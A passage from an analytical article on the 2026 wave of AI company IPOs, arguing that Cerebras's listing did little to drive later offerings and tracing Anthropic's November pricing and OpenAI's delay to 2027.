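The Next Web reported in May that OpenAI had been preparing for an IPO in the last quarter of 2026, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned that it was not yet ready to be a public company. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

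### Would they have listed anyway?

The order of events is the best evidence that Cerebras did not start the wave of AI listings. SpaceX filed in April, before Cerebras had proposed a price. When Cerebras listed, Anthropic was already discussing an October IPO with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. A company of that size needs many months to prepare its accounts and choose its banks, so a good first day for Cerebras could at most have encouraged existing plans.

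Other listings may have influenced the Cerebras IPO more than it influenced them. Muehlbauer described a race to finish deals before SpaceX took up investors' money and attention. Nick Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, told Morningstar that Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good", before bigger companies could overshadow it. These accounts suggest that Cerebras went public in May partly because SpaceX was due to follow in June.

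A rising market would also explain Cerebras's reception and the later filings. Share prices were already near record highs when Cerebras began its roadshow, and the recovery in listings had started before it filed. Anthropic could also have expected strong demand for its shares however Cerebras, a much smaller company, fared. Its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April. Investors were offering to buy in at a valuation of around $800 billion, more than twice that of its last funding round, which had closed two months earlier.

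The Cerebras IPO may still have had some influence. Banks use recent deals to show clients what investors will pay, and before May they had no recent American IPO of an AI company that had gone this well. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft only weeks after Cerebras's debut. But SpaceX's sale that same month was a far better guide for a company hoping to raise tens of billions of dollars. Companies also rarely credit another company's IPO for their own, and Anthropic gave no reason for its timing in its announcement.

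Later events make it less likely that the Cerebras IPO had a large influence on other AI listings. If the other companies had been watching Cerebras's shares, they should have gone public when the price was high and waited when it was low. Instead, OpenAI confirmed its delay in mid-September, two weeks before a Cerebras executive sold shares at $204. Anthropic sold its own shares in November, when Cerebras was trading at about half its IPO price.

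The Cerebras IPO helped companies outside AI even less. The Next Web counted 31 technology IPOs in 2025, down from 121 four years earlier, and suggested that investors might now pay good prices only for companies that build AI infrastructure.

### What the autumn fall did to the queue

The fall in AI shares threatened Anthropic's IPO but did not stop it. On 6 November, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that investors were resisting a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that the November date was in doubt. Anthropic's growth had also slowed, and investors wanted to see its October revenue before committing.

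Anthropic then changed its terms overnight. It first sent banks a plan to sell 867 million shares at $70 to $80, then told them the pricing information was wrong, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026). On 10 November it published a slightly smaller plan, for 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*, reported that the valuations under discussion had fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before the company filed at $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, counting shares promised but not yet issued.

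Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, wrote that Anthropic was going public at just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory, and that OpenAI's decision to wait was "seeming wiser by the day".

Two days later Anthropic listed at $83 a share, above the top of its range. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, based on the share count implied by its filing. Investors had reportedly been resisting that valuation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, which implies that it sold about 980 million shares, many more than it had planned nine days earlier, though the total may include extra shares for the banks.

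Investors who got Anthropic shares at the IPO price did well on the first day, but those who bought at the opening did badly. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $97 within half an hour (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). They closed 17% above the IPO price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.3%. American share indexes were at their lowest in seven months (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

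Anthropic's 17% gain is about average for an American IPO and suggests that it underpriced its shares by much less than Cerebras did. Anthropic's IPO investors were ahead by about $14 billion at the close, which was more than Cerebras's investors gained but much less relative to the money raised.

Anthropic's success is weaker evidence of public demand than $81.3 billion suggests, because its suppliers helped. Parekh wrote that companies in the AI chip supply chain planned to buy $26 billion of shares, about 40% of what Anthropic then hoped to raise. Those companies benefit when Anthropic has more money to spend on computing. A smaller AI company could not count on the same support, so Anthropic's IPO doesn't prove that such a company could have listed in November on good terms.

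The fall in AI shares may have made OpenAI's delay more expensive, but it cannot have caused it, because Altman announced the delay weeks before the market peaked. In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic had raised four times as much from the public two weeks earlier, so Barmann's praise for OpenAI's patience now looks premature.

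The three giants may also have drawn money away from the rest of the market, as Muehlbauer had feared SpaceX would. In May, the lowest projection for their combined fundraising was $150 billion. SpaceX and Anthropic alone have since raised $156.3 billion, and OpenAI has yet to list. Some funds probably sold other AI shares to buy into the new listings, which could have added to Cerebras's losses in the autumn, but there is no direct evidence of such sales.

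OpenAI's delay in listing affects Cerebras more than anything Anthropic or SpaceX has done, because Cerebras depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, so it is unlikely to miss payments soon. But until it lists, it will have to pay for Cerebras's first deliveries from revenue and whatever it can raise from private investors.
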